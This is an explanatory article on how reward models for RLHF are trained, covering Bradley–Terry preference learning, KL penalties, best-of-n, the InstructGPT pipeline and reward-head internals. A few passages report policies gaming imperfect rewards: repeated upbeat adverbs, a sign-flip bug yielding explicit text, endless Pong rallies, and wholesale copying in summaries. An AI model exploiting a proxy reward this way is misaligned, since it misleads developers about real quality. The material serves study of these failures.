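# Reward models trained on human and AI feedback: how they are built and what they represent internally

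## What a reward model is and where it is used

A reward model is a neural network that takes a task and a proposed output and returns one number, a score used as a proxy for a judge's preference. Developers train it on pairs of outputs for the same task. A person, or sometimes another model, picks the better output in each pair, and training adjusts the network until the picked output tends to score higher. Developers then use the scores to train or steer a second model, usually the language model behind a chatbot. Some researchers call reward models preference models.

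The second model changes its behaviour to raise its score, so what the reward model measures in practice shapes that behaviour, whether or not it matches what the judges intended. Researchers have a fairly settled method for building reward models and many ways of testing their scores, but they know much less about what these models represent internally.

### Goals that people recognise but cannot write down

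For many tasks, a person can tell a good result from a bad one but cannot write a formula that does so. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. Any formula for success would have to use the robot's sensor readings, and a simple one that roughly captures the goal will often reward behaviour that satisfies the formula but leaves the table dirty. A person cannot always show the robot what to do either, because people cannot demonstrate movements for a body with many joints and a non-human shape. A person also cannot score everything the robot does, because training may take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience.

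The researchers learned the scoring rule from a small number of human judgements, then used it to score the system's behaviour. People watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and said which they preferred. They gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach it new behaviours, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip.

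Text raises the same difficulty. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) notes that critics of ROUGE, a common automatic measure of summary quality, have found that it agrees poorly with human judgement. Training a model to imitate human-written summaries also has a weakness, because the training objective does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice of synonym.

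### From judgements to a trained chatbot

Suppose a user asks a chatbot why the sky is dark at night. The language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token and draws one. The model therefore defines a probability, written π(y | x), for every possible answer y to a question x. Researchers use the term "policy" for the model whose behaviour they are training or selecting. The reward, written r(x, y), is the number assigned to answer y for question x.

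Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for changing a policy so that it earns more reward. In the version mostly used for language models, the policy is the language model itself. It writes several answers, each answer is scored, and the method makes answers that score above the policy's average more probable and those below it less probable. If one answer scores 1.5 and another −0.5, the update favours the first over the second. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a widely used algorithm of this type.

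Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, work out the size of the push for a simplified policy in which answers do not influence one another. An answer's logit, the raw number that the policy converts into a probability, changes at the rate

π(y) × (r(y) − V),

where V is the policy's current average reward. The first factor has a consequence that is easy to miss. An answer the policy almost never gives receives almost no push, however wrong its score, while a common and mediocre answer can hold up training for a long time. How much harm a mistaken score does thus depends on what the policy already tends to write.

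People cannot provide all the scores. In an early application to text, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, collected at most 60,000 human labels per task, but their policy went through two million rounds of writing and scoring. The reward model learns from the human labels and then scores as many answers as training needs.

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, is a clear case of the full pipeline. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired 40 contractors and proceeded in three steps:

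1. The contractors wrote example answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on them, which means continuing its training on a small, chosen set of examples. This set covered about 13,000 prompts, the texts to which the model responds.
2. The contractors ranked the models' answers to 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model to predict which answer they would prefer.
3. The fine-tuned model answered 31,000 prompts for which there were no human labels at all. The reward model scored the answers, and PPO adjusted the policy.

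The contractors preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to answers from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, they preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues caution that these preferences are mostly those of the contractors and the researchers who instructed them, rather than any broader notion of human values.

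This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Teams can repeat the last two steps, collecting new comparisons of the current policy's answers each time. New comparisons are useful because the policy produces new kinds of answers as it changes, and a reward model trained only on old answers may score the new ones badly. Christiano and colleagues ran the policy, the human comparisons and the reward model's training in parallel. Ziegler and colleagues tried something similar for summaries, but they found that it was hard to debug and that keeping the labels good was even harder, so they recommended working in batches.

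### The penalty for drifting from the starting model

Fresh labels are expensive, so most RLHF training also discourages the policy from moving far from where it began. Write π₀ for the starting model. In place of the raw score r, the policy is rewarded with

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ].

The reward for an answer is its score minus a penalty that grows as the policy comes to favour that answer more than the starting model did. The coefficient β scales the penalty. If the policy is ten times as likely as the starting model to give an answer, the logarithm of that ratio is about 2.3, and with β at 0.1 the penalty is 0.23 points. The average of this logarithm over the policy's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, so the penalty is called the KL penalty. KL divergence is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and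 it is zero only when the two are identical.

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm of that probability is a sum with one term per token. Implementations usually apply the penalty at each token and add the reward model's score once, at the end of the answer, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes.

The penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single answer and keeps its answers similar to those the reward model was trained on. Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy without the penalty to continue passages of fiction, with the reward coming from a classifier of positive and negative product reviews. Instead of continuing the story, the policy produced strings of repeated upbeat adverbs, such as "instantly easily easily easily", and two samples for the same passage opened with the same words.

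For a given reward and a given β, mathematics also settles which policy would be best:

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ).

The ideal policy is the starting model with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its score. When the penalty weight β is 1, a one-point advantage multiplies an answer's odds over another by about 2.7. When β is 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. A light penalty therefore magnifies small differences in score, including mistaken ones. Real training runs do not fully reach this ideal, and some end far from it.

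A programming error by Ziegler and colleagues showed the separate effects of the reward and the penalty. A change to the code flipped the sign of the reward, which alone would usually have produced gibberish, but it also flipped the sign of the penalty. The policy kept writing natural language while it was trained towards the lowest possible scores. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the policy soon wrote nothing else, whatever the opening passage. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

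A KL penalty limits how far a policy can exploit a bad score but does not correct the score. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) add in *Helping or Herding?* that developers want the policy to move away from its starting point wherever the improvement is real, so a tighter penalty can also limit real improvements.

### Best-of-n and other uses

A reward model can also improve answers without further training the policy. In best-of-n, the policy writes n answers to the same question, the reward model scores them, and the user receives only the highest-scoring one. The policy must generate n times as much text for each question.

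Best-of-n sampling also modestly shifts the distribution of answers away from the starting model. The KL divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for n = 16 and 3.2 for n = 64. Ziegler and colleagues let their reinforcement learning runs go to 6 nats for one writing task and 10 for another. Researchers have often treated the formula as the exact divergence, but *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives an example in which the gap between the formula and the true value is unbounded. Eisenstein and colleagues report that best-of-n tends to beat reinforcement learning at small distances from the starting model. Best-of-n is also convenient for studying a reward model, because it avoids the complications of training a policy.

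Developers also use reward models to pick out good answers for a model to imitate. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, also covers their use to guide a model while it works through a problem and to filter machine-written training data. Early reward models judged a narrow quality, such as the usefulness of a summary, but *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) describes a growing number of general ones that score answers across many tasks.

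Not all reinforcement learning on language models needs a learned reward. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer against a known solution or run the code. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) discusses these verifiable rewards alongside RLHF and a newer approach in which a language model grades each answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Explanations, advice and creative writing rarely have one correct answer, so they still need a judge. *RRC* (2026) trains reward models on about 40,000 labelled comparisons and uses them for open-ended conversation, where no rule can supply the score. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) points out that rubric grading loses information, because the judge may identify particular faults but standard training keeps only the final score, and many different answers near the top of the scale can receive the same one. Even automatic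 checks only approximate what developers want. Shang and colleagues note that unit tests cover only some of a program's behaviour and that mathematical checkers usually ignore the intermediate steps.

### The network inside

Policies and reward models for text are normally both transformers, the type of neural network used in current language models. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. A token's hidden state is its vector at a given layer.

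Each part of a layer reads the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. Nothing overwrites the vector outright. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream, and describe it as a channel through which the layers communicate. For any one token, the final hidden state is

h_final = h_embed + Σ (attn_ℓ + mlp_ℓ),

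that is, the token's initial vector plus what the attention part and the MLP of every layer ℓ have added to it. Information that an early layer writes into the stream stays there unless a later layer removes it.

A language model's output layer converts the last hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, often tens of thousands of them, and these scores become the probabilities for the next token. A reward model has the same earlier layers, but its output layer is a reward head, a single linear layer that turns the last hidden state into one number. One of the reward models that *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) examines has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. Its score is a weighted sum of the 4,096 numbers in the last hidden state, so information about the question and answer can affect the score only through those numbers.

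### Equal test results, different reasons

Researchers usually test a reward model by measuring how often it gives the higher score to the answer people preferred, using comparisons that were not in its training data. Two models can be equally accurate on this test while relying on different properties of the text. One might score answers by whether they are correct and another by whether they look thorough, and their accuracies will match as long as the correct answer in each test pair is also the one that looks more thorough.

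Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of the same language model from scratch, varying only the random seed, which determines the starting parameters and the sample of text that the model reads. They then trained each copy as a reward model five times, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task at each of three model sizes. At the middle size, the 25 models for chatbot helpfulness had nearly the same accuracy, averaging 68.5% with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time. Reinforcement learning on summaries increased the disagreement.

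Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies on five of the helpfulness reward models, one from each pretraining run, and the policies diverged visibly. In the human comparisons, about 8% of answers contained a list, among preferred and rejected answers alike. For three of the five policies, that share rose to roughly 50%. Chance in the reinforcement learning may explain part of the split between those three and the other two. But the rate of lists in the data gave no reason to favour them, and the reward models' near-identical accuracies did not predict the difference. Averaging the five scores did not help either, because enough of the models shared the fault. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a general reason to expect this. Reward models that start from the same pretrained network tend to make correlated errors, and averaging preserves shared errors.

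*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward heads on a partly shared network, using the same roughly 50,000 comparisons for each. Their scores for identical answers differed by more than a constant shift. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) found that policies trained on reward models of similar accuracy could perform quite differently. This is partly because accuracy depends only on which of two answers scores higher. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that a reward model with perfect accuracy can still train a policy arbitrarily slowly if it gives nearly equal scores to the answers the policy is likely to write.

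Observing the trained policy reveals some of these differences, but only after training, and often without showing their cause. The summarising policies of Ziegler and colleagues copied 71% of their sentences for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles whole from the source. Copied sentences are usually accurate, and labellers in a hurry could check for copying faster than they could check for accuracy, so it was unclear whether the reward model had learned to reward accuracy or just copying. The policies were selective enough to skip greetings and other preamble, but so was the original model before any training on rewards. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that they could not credit the reward model with anything beyond a preference for copied text.

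Answering that kind of question requires examining the hidden states from which the score is computed. Researchers have built many tools for examining hidden states in language models, but most rely on the vocabulary output layer, which a reward model lacks. Nadaf says this is why, as late as 2026, there were many tests of reward models' behaviour but few studies of their internal workings.

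## Learning a reward function from comparisons

A preference pair records which of two outputs a judge picked, but not how good either was. To train a reward model, developers need a rule that turns many such choices into a score for a single output. Christiano and colleagues introduced the usual rule to deep reinforcement learning in 2017, applying it to video clips of simulated robots and games. Developers now use the same rule to train reward models for text.

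Parts of the method predate the 2017 paper. In 2012 and 2014, Riad Akrour and colleagues trained simple systems from preferences, using rewards built from hand-coded features. Aaron Wilson and colleagues (2012) used comparisons between short clips, but software judged them. TAMER, a system by Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, learned a reward from people's feedback on much easier tasks than those in the 2017 paper. Christiano and colleagues' contribution was to make the approach work with deep networks and complex behaviour. Akrour's judges had compared whole runs. By using short clips instead, Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons with less than ten times the human effort.

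### Three processes at once

The policy and the reward model learn side by side, through three processes:

1. The policy acts in a simulator or game, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to raise the total reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The system cuts pairs of clips from the recordings and shows them to a person, who says which is better.
3. Supervised learning, which fits a network to labelled examples, adjusts the reward model to match the comparisons collected so far.

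The three processes run without waiting for one another. The first sends recordings to the second, the second sends judgements to the third, and the third sends the updated reward model back to the first. The reward therefore keeps changing while the policy trains, so the researchers chose reinforcement learning algorithms that tolerate this.

Each clip lasts one to two seconds, which is 25 time steps in the Atari games and 15 to 60 in the robot tasks. The team chose the shortest clips for which the time people needed to judge them grew in proportion to clip length, because with very short clips people spent most of their time working out what they were looking at. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison.

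The person can choose either clip, call a tie, or answer "can't tell". The system discards the "can't tell" answers and stores each of the others as a triple (σ¹, σ², μ), where σ¹ and σ² are the clips and μ is a pair of preference weights that sum to 1. A choice of the first clip gives μ = (1, 0), and a tie gives (0.5, 0.5).

### From a choice to a loss

The reward model gives a number to every time step. Let R₁ and R₂ be the sums of these numbers over the two clips. The predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is

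P(σ¹ ≻ σ²) = exp(R₁) / [exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂))].

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. Elo ratings in chess work similarly. The difference between two players' ratings gives the estimated chance that one beats the other.

Training then minimises the cross-entropy loss, a standard penalty for giving low probability to what actually happened:

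loss = −Σ [ μ(1) log P(σ¹ ≻ σ²) + μ(2) log P(σ² ≻ σ¹) ],

with the sum running over all stored triples.

If the clip totals are 2.0 and 0.5, the difference is 1.5, and the formula gives a probability of 0.82 that the person prefers the first clip. The loss is −log 0.82, or 0.20, if the person picks the first clip, and −log 0.18, or 1.70, if the person picks the second. The size of the loss's gradient with respect to the difference equals the probability the model gave to the clip the person did not pick, so it is 0.18 in the first case and 0.82 in the second.

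Christiano and colleagues made one change to the formula. They assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, because people make careless mistakes even when one clip is obviously better. The prediction in the example becomes 0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.79. The change matters most when the two totals are far apart. If they differ by 10 points, a mistaken label produces a loss of about 10 under the plain formula. With the adjustment, no prediction falls below 0.05, so the loss on any label is at most about 3.

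Each judgement applies to a whole clip and does not identify which moment led to the preference. The reward model can learn this only by being fitted to many clips that share some moments and differ in others.

### Only differences count

If the totals in the example were 12.0 and 10.5, the probability would still be 0.82. Adding a constant to every reward does not change the predicted preference between clips of equal length, so the average level of a learned reward is arbitrary. Christiano and colleagues therefore shifted the rewards to a mean of zero and rescaled them to a fixed standard deviation before using them to train the policy.

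Comparisons do carry information about the scale of the rewards. Doubling both totals would raise the prediction from 0.82 to 0.95, so the more consistently judges choose, the larger the fitted gaps. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that if judges make errors exactly as the formula describes, unlimited comparisons reveal the relative sizes of rewards, because a narrow gap produces more errors than a wide one. If judges never err, comparisons reveal only the order. Christiano and colleagues could discard the scale because multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which behaviour earns the most. It changes only how the reward interacts with settings such as the learning rate. The scale does matter under a KL penalty, because halving all the scores has the same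 effect on the best policy as doubling β.

Adding a constant to the reward at every step can change an agent's best plan without changing any comparison between clips of equal length. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes a grid on which an agent loses one point per step until it reaches a goal, so its best plan is to get there quickly. If two points are added to every step, the agent gains one point per step, and its best plan is never to reach the goal. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by removing variable-length episodes, although their stated reason was that the end of an episode reveals information about the task.

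In text, the two answers in a pair usually respond to the same question, so adding a different constant to the rewards for each question's answers doesn't change the loss. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, see no theoretical need to limit pairs to the same question and argue for comparing answers to different questions as well. They reason that such answers tend to differ more in quality, which makes them easier to label correctly.

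### Several reward models and a choice of questions

Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble of reward models, usually three. Each was trained on its own random sample of the stored triples, drawn with replacement, so a triple could appear several times or not at all. They normalised each model's outputs separately, then averaged them across models.

For each network, the researchers held out a fraction 1/e of the data, about 37%, as a validation set. A network that memorises its training data does much worse on these examples, which it has not trained on. To limit memorisation, the researchers penalised large weights and adjusted the penalty during training so that the loss on the held-out examples stayed 10% to 50% higher than the loss on the examples used for training.

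The ensemble also determined which clips people saw. The system drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed, had each reward model predict the preferred clip, and sent people the pairs on which the predictions varied most. Labels for these pairs should be more informative than labels for pairs on which the predictions match. The researchers called this method a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

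Later results are more favourable. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark in which programs imitate judges with various human failings. On a task where a four-legged robot had to walk, choosing pairs by disagreement beat random choice, even though the simulated judge declared more ties on the disputed pairs. *B-Pref* used a newer learning algorithm, so the two findings are not directly comparable, and the benefit probably depends on the task.

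### Robots, Atari games and a backflip

Most of the 2017 experiments used tasks that already had a reward formula. The researchers hid the formula from the system and used it to measure the result. They compared training on human labels with training on synthetic labels and with ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. The synthetic labels came from a program that always picks the clip with the higher true reward.

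On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 labels were enough to come close to ordinary reinforcement learning, though training was less stable. With 1,400 synthetic labels, the policies did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. The researchers tentatively suggest that this is because the learned reward also gives credit to behaviour that usually leads to success, which helps the policy earlier. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, except on Ant, a walking robot, where they did markedly better. Contractors were instructed to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this was a better guide than the upright bonus in the original reward formula.

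Seven Atari games were harder. The team collected 5,500 human labels per game, which often worked about as well as a set of synthetic labels 40% smaller. On Breakout and Space Invaders, even policies trained on synthetic labels never matched those trained on the true reward, although they improved a great deal. On Enduro, a driving game, however, the policy trained on human labels outperformed one trained on the game's own score with a closely related algorithm. A policy that explores at random seldom overtakes another car and so seldom earns points, but the human judges favoured any progress towards overtaking. On Qbert, the policy trained on human labels failed to get past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to follow.

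The researchers also trained behaviours that had no reward formula, judging the comparisons themselves. They used 900 comparisons to teach a one-legged robot to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, 800 to teach a two-legged runner to move forward on one leg, and about 1,300 to teach a car in the game Enduro to keep level with the traffic.

Each result with human labels on the standard tasks comes from a single run, while the others are averages of three or five runs, so the differences on individual tasks are uncertain. Five thousand human labels took about five hours of work, worth roughly $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computing for an Atari run cost about $25, so cutting the number of labels further would have saved little.

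### When the labels come only at the start

The researchers also removed parts of the method one at a time, using synthetic labels. In the robot tasks, comparing single frames instead of clips would have required far more comparisons for the same result. They also trained the reward model to predict each clip's true total reward instead of the outcome of comparisons. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, where the size of rewards varies widely, but neither approach was consistently better on Atari.

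When Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the beginning of training, the policy for Pong, a table-tennis game, sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to try to win any. It kept the ball in play in extremely long rallies, repeating the same sequence of moves. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward, and no new labels arrived to correct it. The researchers concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the policy learns.

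Fresh labels help a reward model keep guiding the current policy, but they do not guarantee that it will work for another policy. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, froze trained reward models and used them to train new policies from scratch. In a simulated running task, they kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied how long the original policy trained, up to eight million steps. Longer training improved the original policy but made the new policies worse. They attribute this to the skilled policy producing mostly good clips, which teach the reward model little about the clumsy behaviour a new policy starts with. They did not see the same effect of training length in a small grid world, but single reward models there sometimes gave high scores to places the clips barely covered. Averaging five reward models removed the resulting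 failures. All the labels were synthetic and the tasks simple, so the cause may differ in larger systems.

### What the Bradley–Terry model assumes

Sun and colleagues derive the formula from one set of assumptions. They assume that each answer to a question has a single true value, and that each judge adds a personal error to the value of each answer and picks the answer with the higher result. They also assume that the difference between the two errors follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve, with the same spread for every pair. Under these assumptions, judges disagree only because of their errors.

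Under these assumptions, if people prefer A to B 73% of the time, A's score is one point higher than B's. If they also prefer B to C 73% of the time, A's score is two points higher than C's, and these assumptions predict that people will prefer A to C 88% of the time.

The robot and game experiments also assume that a clip is worth the sum of its rewards. Knox and colleagues tested this assumption on 1,812 preferences from 50 people who watched a delivery van move around a grid. They compared it with a regret model, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. The regret model predicted the preferences better, with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.69 for random guessing. People were therefore also considering where the van started and ended up. The 2017 instructions may have reduced this effect, because they told contractors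 to judge only what happened in the clip and to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. The two models make the same predictions when both clips start in the same place, run to the end of the task and involve no chance events. Two complete answers to the same question roughly meet these conditions, so this objection to summing rewards is weaker for text.

### Ties and cycles

The formula has no separate outcome for a tie. A label of (0.5, 0.5) gives the lowest loss when the two totals are equal, so the reward model learns to score the clips alike. It also learns this when half the judges strongly prefer one clip and half strongly prefer the other, so equal scores can mean either indifference or a sharp split. Ties between similar clips do no obvious harm as training labels. On the four-legged robot, Lee and colleagues found that a judge who declared such ties was more useful than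 one who always picked the better clip. Wrong labels were much worse, and policies often did poorly when the simulated judge gave the opposite answer 10% of the time.

Cyclic preferences are a more basic problem. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) gives the example of preferring an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry, and a cherry to an apple. Giving each fruit a single score cannot reproduce these preferences, because the apple would have to score both higher and lower than the cherry. The review *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) says such cycles arise because different attributes decide different comparisons.

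A group can have cyclic preferences even if none of its members does. Suppose one judge ranks three answers A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) discusses this case, known in voting theory as the Condorcet paradox. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split for every pair, although the judges split two to one on each.

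*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) describes a population of three nearly equal groups whose combined preferences form a cycle. A tiny change in the size of one group changes which answer scores highest, and a policy that only maximises the score switches from always giving one answer to always giving another. The paper proposes a network that reads two answers and predicts which one people will prefer. Training then looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, which in this example mixes the three answers almost equally. The switch is abrupt partly because the policy maximises the score alone. With a KL penalty, a tiny difference in score changes the odds of each answer only slightly, unless the penalty weight β is also tiny.

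A network that compares pairs of answers does not score a single answer, so ranking many answers means running it on many pairs. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* instead proposes giving each answer a short list of numbers and comparing two lists with a fixed formula. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) notes that this method can represent cyclic preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, while the computation it needs grows only in proportion to the number of answers.

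Ordinary preference data would seldom reveal a cycle even if one existed. Sun and colleagues point out that a typical dataset compares each answer only once, while finding a cycle among three answers requires comparing all three with each other. When contractors rank several answers, as they did for InstructGPT, the format rules out a cycle within one person's ranking.

### Judges who disagree

Judges may disagree because they want different things, rather than because of noise around a shared value. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that in this case, given unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the standard method fits scores that rank answers by Borda count, a rule from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a judge prefers it to another answer. This average depends on which other answers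 are in the set, so changing the set can change the ranking.

Their example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for students from low-income families, but the information matters a great deal to a minority. Suppose that 80% of users lose one unit of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grant and 20% gain ten. Mentioning it is worth 1.2 units per user on average. But leaving it out wins 80% of the comparisons, so the reward model scores that answer about 1.4 points higher, because the comparisons record which answer each person preferred but not by how much.

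Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. The standard method ranks answers correctly by average benefit if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. The grant example breaks this condition because opinions about one piece of information vary unusually widely. Giving less weight to extreme preferences is not always a fault, since a rule that follows whoever feels most strongly also has dangers.

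In one public dataset, some judges chose the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. Researchers tested reward models trained on this dataset with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness labels preferred the harmful answer in 4% of cases, one trained only on the helpfulness labels did so in 52%, and one trained on both did so in 25%. The model trained on both gave each answer a single score, which didn't show that the two standards were in conflict.

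*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the standard method as a hidden rule for weighing people's interests against one another, and adds that it can give judges a reason to misreport their preferences. Collecting more pairs does not necessarily help. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, pairwise choices cannot identify the different types of judge in a mixed group, and identifying them requires rankings of at least three answers.

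### Whether the order is enough

Sun and colleagues defend the standard method. They prove that, given enough comparisons and a reasonably smooth true reward, a neural network trained with the Bradley–Terry loss recovers the true differences between scores. They also argue that developers do not need the exact differences, because a reward model only has to rank answers correctly to find the best one. On this view, developers can also do without the Bradley–Terry loss and train an ordinary classifier to predict whether an answer will win.

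The second argument holds for best-of-n, since only the top-ranked answer counts. It is weaker for a policy trained with a KL penalty, where the size of each reward gap determines how far the probabilities move. It also fails where chance affects the outcome. Knox and colleagues give the example of a safe action worth 0 and a gamble that loses 10 points half the time and wins the other half. The gamble is the better choice if a win is worth 11 and the worse one if a win is worth 9, but the order of the three outcomes is the same in both cases.

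The proof that the method recovers true differences applies to these uses, but large differences are still hard to measure. Raising a preference rate from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 points to the difference in scores, and telling those two rates apart takes a great many labels. The proof also assumes that all judges share a single true reward, so the objection that judges may want different things remains.

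## Turning a language model into a reward model

The Bradley–Terry loss works with any network that outputs a number. For text, developers usually start with a language model because it has already learned a lot about language and the world. They replace its output layer with a reward head, then continue training it on preference pairs.

### The reward head

A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and hidden states of 4,096 numbers has about 205 million weights in its output layer. The reward head that replaces this layer has 4,096 weights and one bias term. The head usually starts with random weights, so its first scores are uninformative, but the layers below it start with the weights from earlier training.

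The model reads the question and the answer as one text, and the head computes

r(x, y) = w_r · h + b,

where h is the final hidden state at the last token, w_r is the row of weights and b is the bias. The dot means multiplying each number in h by the matching weight and adding up the results. These models pass information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the last token is the only one whose hidden state can reflect the whole answer. Christiano and colleagues' reward model gave a number to every time step of a clip, but a standard reward model for text scores the finished answer once.

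Suppose the hidden state h had only three numbers, w_r were (2, −1, 0), and there were no bias. An answer with h = (1, 0.5, 3) would score 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. Raising the first number by 1 would add two points, and raising the second by 1 would subtract one. Changing the third number would not affect the score.

Nadaf calls w_r the reward direction. The score depends only on the hidden state's position along this direction. A space of 4,096 dimensions has 4,095 independent directions at right angles to w_r, so the final hidden state can hold a lot of information about an answer without that information affecting the score. However, current transformers rescale the hidden state just before the output layer, and the formula is exact only for the rescaled version.

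As with the video clips, the loss depends only on the difference between two scores, which here is w_r · (h_chosen − h_rejected) because the bias cancels out. Stiennon and colleagues therefore shifted the scores after training so that the human-written summaries in their dataset averaged zero. Ouyang and colleagues did the same with their contractors' example answers, so a score above zero from the InstructGPT reward model is higher than the average score of those answers.

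### How the loss changes the network

For one preference pair, the loss is

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected),

where σ is the logistic function. This is the loss from the video-clip experiments without the allowances for ties and careless mistakes. As before, the size of its gradient, and so of a pair's push on the network, is the probability given to the rejected answer, 1 − σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

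| Chosen score minus rejected score | Loss | Size of gradient |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 6 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

When the model ranks a pair wrongly by two points, the gradient of the loss with respect to the score gap is about 49 times as large as when it ranks a pair correctly by four. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs the model still gets wrong or barely gets right. The gradient never reaches zero, however, so repeated passes over the same pairs keep widening the score gaps between responses that are already in the right order.

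Under plain gradient descent, each pair changes w_r by an amount proportional to

(1 − σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)) × (h_chosen − h_rejected).

Training turns the reward direction w_r towards whatever separates the chosen answers from the rejected ones. If the chosen answers tend to be both more accurate and longer, both differences contribute to the same vector, and the loss does not distinguish between them. Training also changes the layers below the head, moving the hidden states of chosen answers along w_r and those of rejected answers in the opposite direction.

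### From summaries to InstructGPT

Stiennon and colleagues built their reward models from language models already fine-tuned to summarise Reddit posts. They trained for a single pass through the data, trying at least seven learning rates, which set the size of each update, and between three and ten random seeds. The order of the data and the head's random starting weights both affected the result, so the researchers kept the model that did best on held-out comparisons.

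One study trained reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the number of parameters raised it by about 1.8.

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues sped up labelling by asking contractors to rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. With nine answers, each answer appears in eight pairs, so one pass could update the model on the same text eight separate times.

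The team solved this by putting all the pairs from a prompt into the same update and averaging their losses:

loss = −[2 / (K(K − 1))] Σ log σ(r_better − r_worse),

with the sum running over every pair in the ranking. This stopped the overfitting and greatly improved accuracy on held-out comparisons. It also saved computing, because the network had to process each answer only once. For nine answers that means nine passes through the network, whereas handling the 36 pairs separately would take 72.

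InstructGPT used a single reward model with 6 billion parameters for policies of every size. Reward models with 175 billion parameters could reach a lower loss on held-out data, but their training was less stable and using them required far more compute. The 6-billion-parameter model started as a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on public language tests, a choice made mostly for historical reasons. Starting from GPT-3 itself or from the model fine-tuned on the contractors' answers gave similar results.

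### Fresh comparisons every week

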